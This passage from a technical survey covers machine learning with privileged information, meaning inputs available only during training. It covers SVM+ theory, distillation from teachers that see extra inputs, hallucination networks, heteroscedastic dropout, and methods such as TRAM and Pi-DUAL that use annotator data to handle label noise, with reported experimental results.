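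Pechyony and Vapnik's *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010) gives conditions under which the fast rate holds. It analyses Privileged ERM, a simplified relative of SVM+ based on empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the rule with the lowest training error. Privileged ERM picks a decision rule and a correcting function together, and penalizes the pair whenever the rule's loss on an example exceeds the correcting function's loss. The main assumption is that some available correcting function reproduces, from x*, the best rule's loss on every possible case. Under this and some technical conditions, the learned rule's error can approach the best rule's at the rate 1/n even where ordinary learning converges only at 1/√n. If no correcting function matches the best rule's losses, the fast rate remains but the error may converge to a higher value.

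They illustrate the gain with a distribution over four points on a line, with a parameter ε that can be arbitrarily small. When ε = 0.001, the best threshold rule has an error of 24.8%, and a quite different rule has 25.1%. An ordinary learner has trouble telling the two apart, and its guarantee stays at the slow rate up to about 55,000 examples. The teacher then places the four points in a different order in x*, so that no correcting function makes the same mistakes as the inferior rule. The best correcting function compatible with that rule has an error of 50%, so it is easy to eliminate, and the fast rate holds from 12 examples onwards.

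The example proves that such gains can exist, but the teacher designed x* knowing which rule to eliminate. The ordinary learner's guarantee also reaches the fast rate eventually, so the advantage holds only over a range of sample sizes. One function of x* in the example predicts the label perfectly but is useless as a correcting function because no rule on x can match it. An x* that predicts the outcome well may therefore be poor at identifying which examples are difficult for a model that sees only x.

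Sharoni and Sabato later disproved Pechyony and Vapnik's claim that the VC dimension of the combined learning problem is exactly h + h*. They constructed sets of rules and correcting functions that each have dimension d, but whose combination has dimension 3d rather than 2d. They also proved a corrected upper limit of about 13.8(h + h* + 1) for yes-or-no losses. The dimension still grows in proportion to h + h*, but the guarantee may need many more examples than the original formula implied.

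Sharoni and Sabato then asked when the guarantee for Privileged ERM can be better than the one for ordinary learning. In their version, the correcting function marks training examples to ignore, and each ignored example counts as one error. The ignored examples plus the remaining errors therefore cannot total less than the ordinary training error. Any improvement must come from smaller uncertainty terms, but learning which examples to ignore adds its own uncertainty, which grows with h*. They show that the privileged guarantee can be better only if h* is at most about 2.25h.

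For linear rules, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. If x is an image of 100 pixels, the limit allows x* to have roughly 226 features. If x is 20 blood tests, x* can have about 46, which is enough for a radiologist's checklist but not for the raw pixels of a scan. These figures are rough because the result is asymptotic, but they suggest that an expert's short description is a more suitable x* under the theory than data from a better instrument, which usually have more features than x.

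The limit applies to worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may behave differently. It also concerns methods that count mistakes, whereas an SVM adds up slacks. A few extreme outliers can therefore shift an SVM's boundary a long way. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that x* could still help an SVM by identifying the outliers, even if x* has many features. For SVM+ itself, Pechyony and Vapnik left the error bound as an open problem.

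### The 2009 experiments

Vashist and Vapnik tested SVM+ on proteins, a time series and handwritten digits. Pechyony and Vapnik describe the results as showing a clear advantage over ordinary learning in all three areas.

For the proteins, K was a profile kernel, which scores how well two amino-acid sequences match, and K* was based on MAMMOTH, which measures the similarity of two three-dimensional structures. Vapnik reports that training with structures cut the error at least fivefold in 9 of the 77 pairs of families, and by a factor of 1 to 1.6 in 27. The table shows five of the 30 pairs whose error rates he lists.

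| Pair of protein families | Sequence only | Structure in training only | Structure in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| c.36.1 and c.68.1 | 8.9% | 0% | 0% |
| a.118.1 and e.8.1 | 22.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| c.55.1 and c.55.3 | 45.1% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| a.118.1 and d.2.1 | 41.5% | 24.5% | 3.8% |
| a.26.1 and c.68.1 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0% |

Averaged over all 30, the error was 20.1% with sequences alone, 12.4% with structures added in training only, and 1.3% with structures available at test time as well. Training with x* thus achieved about 40% of the improvement gained by having it at both stages. This is a large effect, but the task suits the method unusually well. Gavrilov notes that human experts assign proteins to these families based on their three-dimensional structures. The privileged input is therefore close to the definition of the label, which is why a machine that also has it at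 test time makes almost no errors.

The time series came from the Mackey-Glass equation, in which a quantity's rate of change depends on its present value and on its value some time earlier. The ordinary input x was the four latest values of the series, s(t − 3) to s(t), and the task was to predict whether s(t + Δ) would be higher than s(t). The privileged input x* was four values around the target time, two just before it and two just after. A machine with x* only has to interpolate between known values, while one with x alone has to extrapolate. The equation has no random part, so no unforeseeable events affect the later values. A patient's later symptoms are less predictable, so a gain on this series is weak evidence about forecasts of medical outcomes.

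The digit experiment, with the poetic descriptions as x*, used up to 100 training images. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, repeated it with 100 runs for each training size and obtained similar error rates for both SVM and SVM+. They describe the original design as idealized because its validation set was large enough for near-optimal tuning. A hospital with as many labelled cases as that validation set would use most of them for training. The replication shows that the result is stable, but not whether random features in place of the descriptions would have produced the same gain.

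### Privileged information as weights

Lapin and colleagues reran the experiment to check a theorem about what SVM+ does with x*. A weighted SVM gives each training example its own constant cᵢ in place of the common C:

minimize ½‖w‖² + Σ cᵢξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

For every SVM+ solution, there is provably a weighted SVM with the same w. Its weights are cᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ, where αᵢ and βᵢ come from the SVM+ solution. The offset b can differ, because a weighted SVM sometimes has a range of equally good offsets. In the digit experiment, the two classifiers were identical when they shared an offset and differed slightly otherwise. The privileged information x* therefore affects the classifier only through one weight per training example. With 100 training digits, a list of 100 weights could replace the poetic descriptions.

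The reverse does not hold, because SVM+ can produce only certain weights. With these weights cᵢ, the weighted average slack is always at least as large as the plain average, so SVM+ never shifts the emphasis towards easy examples overall. In the ten-biopsy example, the nine easy images stay well within the shared slack of 2 and get zero weight, while the tenth gets their weight as well as its own. On balance, SVM+ emphasizes the hard examples, though one might have expected it to use x* to find outliers and reduce their influence.

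The counterexample has three points on a line, at positions 1, 2 and 3, with labels +1, −1 and +1. Given weights of 4, 6 and 2, the weighted SVM learns f(x) = 3 − 2x, which classifies the first two points correctly and gives the third a slack of 4. The weighted average slack is 8/12 ≈ 0.67 and the plain average is 4/3 ≈ 1.33. SVM+ can't reach this solution with any x* or settings. If the third label came from an inexperienced annotator, a weighted SVM could give it less weight and accept the error, but no encoding of the annotator's inexperience in x* would make SVM+ learn the same rule. SVM+ is therefore poorly suited to privileged information about which labels to distrust.

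Developers who know which examples are doubtful can also set the weights directly. Lapin and colleagues had three people rate the digit images on a five-step scale between the two classes, for 16 ratings per image. They used the average rating to estimate the probability that the label was right, so ambiguous digits had lower weights. This helped with small training sets, but the benefit faded as the sets grew. When they enlarged the training set ninefold by also shifting every digit one pixel in each of eight directions, the weighted SVM was consistently as good as or better than the ordinary one. It also came fairly close to SVM+, which used poetic descriptions of the digits coded into 21 features.

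Lapin and colleagues also learned the weights from data, without any x*, choosing those that gave the lowest error on a validation set. With a very large validation set, this outperformed both SVM and SVM+. In tests on simulated data with smaller validation sets, it still helped when the validation set was twice the size of the training set, but it overfitted when the training set was twice the size of the validation set. Learning one weight per example requires at least about as many validation cases as there are weights. SVM+ avoids this requirement because its correcting function derives all the weights from a few parameters, but those weights are useful only if x* is informative about difficulty.

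## Learning from a teacher that saw more

SVM+ reduces everything the teacher supplies to one weight per training example. Other methods first learn a rule from x*, where learning is often easier, and then train a second model to reproduce that rule from x. Vapnik and Izmailov call their version knowledge transfer.

### Knowledge transfer

Training starts with an SVM that receives x* in place of x. Its rule is a long weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, which Vapnik and Izmailov compress into a shorter sum over m reference points u₁, …, uₘ:

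f*(x*) ≈ β₁K*(u₁, x*) + … + βₘK*(uₘ, x*) + b*.

They call each function K*(uₖ, x*) a frame. For pathology reports, a frame might score how closely a report resembles a typical description of invasive growth. A separate regression for each frame then learns a function φₖ(x) that predicts the frame's value from x. For a new patient, the predictions take the place of the frames:

f(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + βₘφₘ(x) + b*.

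If the predictions are too rough for this, developers can use them as new features and train another classifier on them.

Predicting frames can work better than predicting x*. Suppose x* is the patient's potassium level after surgery, measured as a deviation from normal, and both high and low levels are dangerous. Some preoperative records may fit a very high level and a very low one equally well. The best prediction of the level is then "normal", and a rule applied to it gives a low risk. With the quadratic kernel K*(u, x*) = (u·x*)², the frame is the squared deviation, so its predicted value is large and the risk comes out high. Since f* is a weighted sum of frames, accurately predicting their averages gives the average of f* over the possible values of x*.

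The quadratic kernel never needs more frames than x* has features. With a linear kernel, the rule reduces to one frame, w*·x*. Vapnik and Izmailov expect no gain in that case, because predicting this frame from x is about as hard as the original task.

A simpler variant, tested on aerial video, predicts the privileged features themselves. The task was to detect targets with a wide-angle, low-resolution camera (15 features), and x* came from a narrow-angle, high-resolution camera (116 features). The final classifier received the 15 ordinary features and predictions of the 116 privileged ones. With 192 training examples, it closed almost 70% of the gap in error between the baseline and a classifier that had x* at test time. Its error was still twice that of the classifier with x*, and the baseline's was about four times that of the classifier with x*. The benefit grew with the size of the training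 set, from 64 examples upwards, probably because the regressions that predict the privileged features also need data.

### Generalized distillation

Developers can also skip the frames and train the student on the teacher's predictions. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used this technique, distillation, in 2015 to compress large neural networks into small, fast ones. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined it with Vapnik's setting under the name generalized distillation. The algorithm has three steps:

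1. Train a teacher fₜ on the pairs (x*ᵢ, yᵢ).
2. Compute a soft label for every training example, sᵢ = softmax(fₜ(x*ᵢ)/T).
3. Train a student fₛ by minimizing the average over the training examples of

(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, softmax(fₛ(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, softmax(fₛ(xᵢ))).

The softmax function turns a model's scores z₁, z₂, … for the classes into probabilities, exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives high probability to the classes that the target favours. The imitation parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 0 gives the baseline. The temperature T controls how far the soft labels spread over the classes, as in this invented example of a skin lesion:

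| | Melanoma | Atypical mole | Ordinary mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Soft label at T = 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Soft label at T = 4 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

The label is close to a plain "melanoma" at T = 1, but at T = 4 it also shows that the lesion looks much more like an atypical mole than an ordinary one.

Softened labels, however, are no longer accurate probabilities. In the first ECG group, where 30% of patients have a positive echo, T = 4 turns the soft labels 0.95 and 0.02 into 0.68 and 0.27. A student trained only on these labels learns a risk of 39% for a group whose true risk is 30%. With λ = 0.5, it learns 35%. A high temperature can therefore damage calibration even if the teacher's own probabilities are perfect.

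Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on four artificial problems, each with 50 ordinary features and 200 training examples, using λ = T = 1. The table gives the three models' accuracy on new cases, for which only the teacher has x*.

| Privileged input | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance to the true boundary, with noisy labels | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The three features that determine the label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
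| A noise-free copy of x | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Three relevant features, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The student gained a lot in the first two problems, where x* is a fixed function of x. These results show that Vapnik and Izmailov were too pessimistic about linear rules, since the teachers here were linear too. In the third problem, x contains noise that no training method can remove. The best possible classifier from x would be right 75% of the time, so the student could not gain most of the teacher's advantage. In the last problem, nothing in x shows which three features matter for a given example.

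Their image experiments fit the earlier calculations about extra cases. The teacher classified clean colour photographs and the student classified noisy copies, with labels for only 300 images. Distillation did not help the student when it used only those 300 images, but it helped significantly when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the rest of the 50,000 training images. In another experiment, on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, students whose teacher was trained on the full-size images beat the baseline with 300 and 500 examples, and the benefit shrank as the training set grew. Other researchers have since rerun some of these experiments to check whether x* caused the gains.

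### Why soft labels might speed up learning

Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain the gains by comparing two upper bounds on the student's excess error. Write Cₛ and Cₜ for the flexibility of the student's and the teacher's sets of functions. A student that learns from hard labels has a bound of the order

Cₛ/√n + εₛ,

where εₛ is the error that remains because no function in the student's set is quite right. The teacher is supposed to learn at the fast rate, Cₜ/n + εₜ, thanks to its better input. If the student then learns to imitate the teacher at the rate Cₛ/n^α + εₗ, with α between ½ and 1, its total excess error is at most of the order

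(Cₛ + Cₜ)/n^α + εₜ + εₗ.

This is lower than the first bound if the teacher's set of functions is simple, the errors εₜ and εₗ are small, and α is greater than ½. With 10,000 examples, raising α from ½ to ¾ reduces 1/n^α from 0.01 to 0.001.

The argument therefore depends on imitation being faster than ordinary learning, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe but do not prove. They reason that a soft label contains a real number for every class, while a hard label only names one class. This is convincing when x determines the soft label. In the first artificial problem, the log-odds of the soft label are a linear function of x, so 51 examples would in principle be enough to solve for the student's 50 weights and one offset. In the first ECG group, by contrast, the student still has to average noisy targets, and there is no reason to expect α to be much above ½.

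### Imitating the features of a missing input

A neural network computes its prediction through a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new set of numbers, called activations or features. A student can learn to match both the teacher's features and its final answer. *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer* (Gupta, Hoffman and Malik, 2015) used features learned from labelled colour images as training targets for networks that received paired, unlabelled depth images.

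Hoffman, Gupta and Darrell (2016), in *Learning With Side Information Through Modality Hallucination*, applied the idea to privileged information. They wanted to detect objects such as beds and lamps in colour photographs, and x* was a depth image, which records the distance to each point in the scene. They trained three networks together: a colour network, a depth network and a "hallucination" network, which receives the colour image but learns to produce the depth network's features. Its special loss at layer l is

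L_hall = ‖σ(A_depth) − σ(A_hall)‖²,

where A_depth and A_hall are the two networks' activations at that layer and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) squeezes each activation into the range from 0 to 1. The total loss is

L = γL_hall + 0.5 ΣL_loc + ΣL_cls.

The two sums cover the position and category errors for each of the three networks and for two pairs of them (colour with depth, and colour with hallucination). Hoffman and colleagues set γ so that L_hall contributed about ten times as much as any other term. They also froze the depth network up to layer l, since otherwise training could have reduced the loss by changing the depth features to match those of the hallucination network. After training, they discarded the depth network and averaged the scores of the other two.

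Minimizing a squared difference pushes the hallucination network towards predicting the average depth features for a given colour image. Like the functions φₖ, it can recover only what can be predicted from x. But it has many more targets than a student that learns from soft labels, because the layer that worked best has 9,216 activations for each candidate region of the image.

Hoffman and colleagues measured success by mean average precision, which is similar to AUPRC but averaged over 19 kinds of object. The colour network alone scored 26.6, and adding the hallucination network raised this to 30.5. But two ordinary colour networks with different starting weights scored 29.0 together, so only 1.5 of the 3.9 points can be due to the depth images. With a larger hallucination network, the scores were 29.9 for one colour network, 32.7 for two and 34.0 with hallucination. Published detectors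 that also received depth images at test time scored between 41.2 and 47.1.

The hallucination network's starting weights and the choice of layer to match mattered as much as the loss. In validation tests, the colour network alone scored 20.6. Adding the hallucination network raised the score to 24.2 when it started from the depth network's weights, but the score was only 20.3 when it started from random ones. Matching a middle layer also worked better than matching one of the last three. Predicting the depth image itself scored 22, compared with 27 without any use of depth. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this at least partly to their detector, which they had trained on real depth images and did not adapt to predicted ones.

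### Better teachers and worse students

The teacher in generalized distillation receives only x*. Yang and colleagues compared it with a teacher that receives both x and x*, as in their linear model. They used three public datasets for ranking web pages and treated the features most correlated with the label as x*. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant pages appear among the top eight results.

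| Student's training | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only (baseline) | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher with x only | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher with x* only | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Teacher with x and x* | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |

Distillation without x* made almost no difference, so the gains in the last row come from the privileged features. On two datasets, a teacher given only x* made the student worse than the baseline, because the teacher was also worse than the baseline. All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose the best of 100 training epochs (passes through the data) by its score on the test set.

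In Yang and colleagues' Amazon data, a teacher's accuracy was a poor predictor of its student's. Besides the click and add-to-cart teachers, they trained a third that received only the product's position on the page. It scored 1.18 times the baseline, yet its student reached 1.078, between the students of the two much better teachers. Distilling without any privileged feature gave 1.028, and distilling from the average of all three privileged teachers gave 1.112. They report no spread for these scores, so the order of the three students could be due to chance.

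A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that a privileged feature can be too predictive. Yang and colleagues generated an artificial x* from the same relevance ratings and random noise as the label y, and varied how closely the two agreed, with x* identical to y at the extreme. As agreement increased, the student's score first rose and then fell. Their explanation is that a very predictive x* lets the teacher reproduce even the noise in the labels, so its predictions vary almost as much as the hard labels do. The same thing happens to the ECG student if the echo is perfectly accurate.

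They also cite their linear formula as an explanation, but it describes a different effect, in which the student gets worse because the teacher has to estimate more coefficients. Add-to-cart and clicks are each a single feature, so the formula would predict a better student from the more informative of the two. Noise that leaks through x* is the more plausible cause.

### Predicting the privileged input and the label together

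Knowledge transfer trains its regressions first and its classifier afterwards. The regressions therefore spend effort on every detail of x*, whether or not it matters for y. Martínez-García, Vadillo and colleagues, in *Privileged learning via a multi-task distilled approach*, published in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2026, train both parts at once. A network fᵣ predicts x* from x, and a second network f_c receives x together with that prediction and outputs the label. With a single privileged feature, the loss for one example is

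(1/2θ²)(x* − fᵣ(x))² + log θ + (1/τ²) ℓ(y, f_c(x, fᵣ(x))) + log τ.

Training adjusts θ and τ along with the networks, so developers do not have to balance the two tasks by hand. The logarithms stop θ and τ from growing without limit. In two further versions, f_c also learns from the soft labels of a teacher that has the real x*.

They tested these methods on eight tabular datasets and on satellite images. For the tabular datasets, they used the feature most correlated with the label as x*. The last column below shows the share of the error gap between the baseline and the teacher that the best of their three versions closed.

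| Task | Privileged input | Baseline error | Teacher error | Best student error | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Blood glucose | 30.2% | 23.9% | 29.8% | 6% |
| Obesity | Body weight | 11.4% | 2.3% | 10.4% | 11% |
| Speech sounds | One of five measurements | 17.9% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 80% |
| River or highway | Near-infrared image | 12.0% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 89% |

Glucose helps a lot in diagnosing diabetes, but the other features evidently do not predict it well enough to replace it. The near-infrared image, by contrast, seems largely predictable from the colour image. On that task, ordinary distillation closed only 6% of the gap, while separately trained networks closed 74%. Part of these gains may come from the architecture, because the students had two networks and the baseline had one. A baseline with both networks but no x* would show how much.

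Martínez-García and colleagues also examined the cases that the teacher classified correctly and the student did not. In almost all of them, the student's error in predicting x* was larger than the change in x* needed to flip the teacher's answer. Giving the prediction of x* more weight in training, to reduce this error, usually helped when the teacher was nearly perfect. It made the results for diabetes worse, because training then focused less on the label.

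One version of the method also pushes the student away from the teacher's answer whenever the teacher is wrong. This moves the student towards the right answer when there are two classes, but not when there are six, as in the satellite image task. On that task, this version had an error of 28.5%, compared with 18.9% for the baseline and 12.5% for the version without a teacher.

### Foundation models and language models

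Most work on privileged information concerns small training sets, but it could also make very large training runs shorter. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* tests this on a tabular foundation model for finding outliers, a network that developers train once on many artificial tables and then apply to new tables without further training. The developers know how they generated each artificial table, but normally discard this information. Here, a separate network encodes the generating program as a short list of vectors, which serve as x*. The main model receives these vectors during training, while another component learns to reconstruct them from the table. The reconstructions gradually replace the true vectors, so by the end of training the model no longer depends on x*.

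On 57 real datasets, the privileged model performed about as well after 650 epochs as the baseline did after 920, and about as well after 700 as the baseline did after 1,050. These comparisons exclude the encoder's training, and "about as well" means only that the differences were not statistically significant. In another test, simply giving a model 100 summary statistics of each table worked about as well as training it with the generating program in its simpler form. These statistics are ordinary input, since anyone can compute them for a new table.

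With language models, the teacher can be a copy of the student that receives extra text, such as a worked solution, along with the problem. The student receives only the problem and learns to match the copy's probabilities for each word. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, cite several recent reports that such teachers can bias the student's solutions, suppress its self-correction or produce unstable gains, and that more privileged text does not always help. Their own method trains models on records of software agents at work, and uses the extra text to decide how strongly to train on each step instead of having the student imitate the copy. They measure how much a hint about the agent's next action raises the original model's probability of the recorded text, and train more strongly on steps where the increase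 is larger. One small model trained this way solved 59 of 89 programming tasks, up from 54 before training and the same as after ordinary training. It also answered 150 of 198 science questions correctly, compared with 151 before training and 133 after ordinary training. When they trained on every step equally, at the same average strength, the results fell to 50 tasks and 140 questions, which suggests that the hints did identify useful steps. However, a second model solved 27 tasks after training with their method and 31 after ordinary training, and the study includes only a few training runs.

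## Explaining noise with an input that is later averaged out

Distillation and knowledge transfer train a second model to stand in for the one that used x*. Another family of deep methods trains a single network with x* and then removes x* by marginalization. The deployed prediction is the network's average over the values that x* could take for the patient at hand:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, x*) p(x* | x) dx*.

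This is the identity E[q(x, x*) | x] = η(x) again, written for any kind of label.

Training on x, x* and y gives the first factor in the integral. The second factor, the distribution of x* given x, is much harder to get. In the ECG example it was only a single number, the 30% of patients with a positive echo. If x* is the ultrasound recording, developers need a model that can generate every plausible recording for a given ECG, in the right proportions. Building that model is harder than making the diagnosis.

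*Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) describes a common shortcut, which is to draw many values of x* from the training set, regardless of x, and average the network's predictions over them. This is correct only if x* is independent of x. Suppose that 5% of all patients have a positive echo, but 98% of those with the second ECG pattern do. For that pattern, the shortcut gives 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07 instead of 0.93. It also multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of draws. Bokov and colleagues' guarantee for a model deployed by averaging does not cover a distribution estimated from the training records, because it requires one that does not depend on the training sample.

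### Noise with a known average

Lambert, Sener and Savarese (2018), in *Deep Learning under Privileged Information Using Heteroscedastic Dropout*, avoid the problem by choosing a network whose average is trivial to compute. Dropout is a standard technique that randomly disturbs a network's activations during training, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. The Gaussian version multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and a fixed variance. In heteroscedastic dropout, x* sets the variance:

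h⁺(x, x*) = h°(x) ⊙ N(1, h*(x*)).

Here h° computes activations from x, h* uses x* to compute a variance for each activation, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The multipliers average to 1 for any x*, so the average of h⁺ is h°(x), and finding it doesn't require knowing how x* depends on x. For new cases, developers switch off the noise and discard the part of the network that computes the variances.

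Averaging out the noise gives the exact mean of the activations but not of the probabilities computed from them. Suppose the noise multiplies a two-class score of 2 by either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average score is still 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the two noisy probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74. The deployed network can therefore give a more extreme probability than the average it approximates.

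Lambert and colleagues tested the method on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The privileged input was the same photograph with everything outside the object's bounding box blacked out. With 75,000 training images, the method reached 42.3% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for the baseline. The figures were 55.5% and 56.0% with 200,000 images, and 66.8% and 66.7% with 600,000. An input that speeds up learning without changing the accuracy eventually reached should produce this pattern.

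At 75,000 images, ordinary Gaussian dropout reached only 38.8%, and a network that predicted the object's mask as an extra target reached 40.5%. The content of x* may also have helped by a route other than the noise, because the two parts of the network shared their early layers, so training on the blacked-out photographs also shaped layers that the deployed model kept. Lambert and colleagues also prove an error bound that shrinks at the fast rate, 1/n, if x* can make the variance of the network's output arbitrarily small. They leave open whether training finds such a solution.

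### Predicting disease genes

Shu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Disease gene prediction with privileged information and heteroscedastic dropout*, used the method to predict which genes are involved in which diseases. Some gene measurements are expensive, and one widely used dataset on the effects of knocking out genes covers only 500 human genes. The study's data form a network of 3,215 diseases and 12,331 genes, with 3,988 known disease–gene links and other links between similar diseases or similar genes. A graph neural network, which represents each disease or gene using its neighbours, makes the predictions, and a second one with the same architecture sets the dropout variance.

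In tenfold cross-validation, the model beat the same graph network without the second part by 11.7% in AUROC and 12.4% in AUPRC. But x and x* were identical in this comparison, which Shu and colleagues allow by widening the definition of privileged information. The result therefore shows the benefit of learned dropout but provides no evidence about training-only inputs.

In an experiment closer to the privileged setting, Shu and colleagues trained with all gene features and hid a random share of them at test time. Their model stayed ahead of the plain network throughout. Raising the visible share from 10% to 90% improved its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, by only about 3.0%, compared with 2.3% for the plain network. The features seem to matter little for this task, so the steady lead probably comes from the dropout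 again. A control with a constant input would settle this.

### A hurried annotator

Later work uses x* to deal with wrong labels. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) traces label errors in medical images to disagreement between readers, automatic extraction from text, and labels that describe a whole patient instead of one image. It cites two reviews noting that deep networks can memorize such errors and that rare classes are affected most.

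Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. A radiologist labelled 8,000 of them, all correctly. A hurried annotator labelled the other 2,000 no more accurately than a coin toss would, so about 1,000 of those labels are wrong. The privileged input records who labelled each image.

Without x*, the network's predictions move towards 0.8η(x) + 0.1, so a patient with a true risk of 5% gets a prediction of 14%. A large network will also later fit the 1,000 wrong labels. Nothing in the lungs explains these labels, so the network has to memorize details that identify each image, such as a cable across the shoulder or a marker in the corner. These details then influence its predictions for new patients.

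A network that receives x* can fit the data more simply, by predicting 50% for every image the hurried annotator labeled and learning from the image otherwise. Researchers describe this as x* "explaining away" the label noise. The network then learns its image features mainly from the 8,000 good labels.

Averaging over the annotators, however, reintroduces the bias, giving a risk of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Marginalization can protect the features from memorized errors, but it doesn't recover the true risk. In this example every risk shifts by the same rule, so the AUROC stays the same and only calibration gets worse. If the hurried annotator worked nights and saw sicker patients, the shift would depend on x, and the ranking could get worse too.

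### One extractor and two heads

Collier and colleagues' method, TRAM (short for "transfer and marginalize"), has a shared feature extractor φ(x) and two output layers, or heads. One head receives φ(x) and x*, and the other receives only φ(x). Both learn to predict the recorded labels, but only the head with x* updates the extractor. If the head without x* also updated it, the wrong labels would push the extractor towards memorizing images. After training, developers keep the extractor and the head without x*, so prediction takes no more computation than with the baseline.

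This head learns the average without modelling x*. Among all functions of x, p(y | x) is closest on average to p(y | x, x*), and ordinary cross-entropy training on the labels leads towards it. The baseline has the same target, so TRAM's advantage must come from better features.

Collier and colleagues tested this on two image collections with imperfect labels. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs labelled by online workers, and x* was the worker's identity, reaction time and experience. In their version of ImageNet, 16 trained models and one random labeller supplied the labels, and x* was the labeller's identity and confidence. About 79% of the training labels were correct in CIFAR-10H and 68% in ImageNet.

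| Training method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10H | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Averaging over sampled x* | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| TRAM | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Distillation without x* | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Generalized distillation with x* | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| TRAM combined with distillation | 71.8% | 73.8% |

TRAM matched the sampled average, which takes far more computation, but so did distillation without privileged information. The last row's lead over distillation without x*, 1.7 points on CIFAR-10H and 1.2 on ImageNet, is a fairer estimate of what x* adds. Even this lead may come partly from the two-headed architecture, since Provodin and colleagues found that TRAM did equally well on an artificial problem with zeros in place of x*.

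### Which privileged inputs explain errors away

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, varied the privileged input while keeping the images and labels the same. Besides the real annotation data, they tested a flag that marks wrong labels, the recorded label itself, and a "near-optimal" input that contains the flag and, for wrong labels only, the recorded label. The last three are only for diagnosis, because in practice nobody knows which labels are wrong. The table shows TRAM's accuracy on clean test images.

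| Dataset | Correct training labels | Baseline | Real x* | Flag | Recorded label | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 35% | 55.0% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10N | 60% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 48.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60% | 60.4% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-PI | 16% | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 41.0% | 56.5% |

The real annotation data helped on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, where they describe each label separately, but not on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which provide only averages over batches of images. An average over ten images cannot show which one has the wrong label.

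Giving the network the recorded label as x* worked very badly. The head with x* quickly fits every example by copying the label, so the extractor receives almost no training signal and never learns useful features. With the near-optimal input, the network can copy only the wrong labels and must learn the correct ones from the image. A flag that only marks a label as wrong is often less effective because it doesn't include the label itself, so the network still has to fit the wrong label some other way.

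For the hospital, this suggests recording who labelled each image and how long it took, and leaving out anything that nearly restates the label, such as a discharge code. The annotator's name is an imperfect input, because half of the hurried labels are correct and the name does not distinguish them from the incorrect ones.

Enlarging the part that processes x* helped, but enlarging the extractor beyond a certain point reduced accuracy, because it could then memorize wrong labels from the images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also gave every example a random identifying vector, which lets the network memorize a wrong label without using the image. This raised TRAM's accuracy from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N. The vectors contain no information about the annotators, so this gain comes from a change in how the network memorizes.

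### Learning the clean label instead of the average

Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*, argue that methods based on averaging sometimes lose to methods without x* because they still aim at the noisy distribution. Their network computes its scores for the classes as

h(x, x*) = [1 − γ(x*)] f(x) + γ(x*) ε(x*).

The prediction network f takes only the image as input. The noise network ε and the gate γ take only x*, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Training fits h to the recorded labels, but only f is deployed, with no averaging. In the X-ray example, γ can be near 1 for the hurried annotator, whose labels then barely affect f, so the patient with a true risk of 5% should get a prediction near 5% instead of 14%.

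The table compares Pi-DUAL with the baseline, the best competing method without x*, and TRAM with random vectors. All results come from Wang and colleagues' own runs. The last column shows Pi-DUAL with the random vectors as its only x*.

| Dataset | Baseline | Best without x* | TRAM with random vectors | Pi-DUAL | Pi-DUAL, random vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51.1% | 51.3% | 66.8% | 71.3% | 53.5% |
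| CIFAR-10N | 80.6% | 86.6% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4% | 64.0% | 61.1% | 64.2% | 61.8% |
| ImageNet-PI, less noise | 68.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
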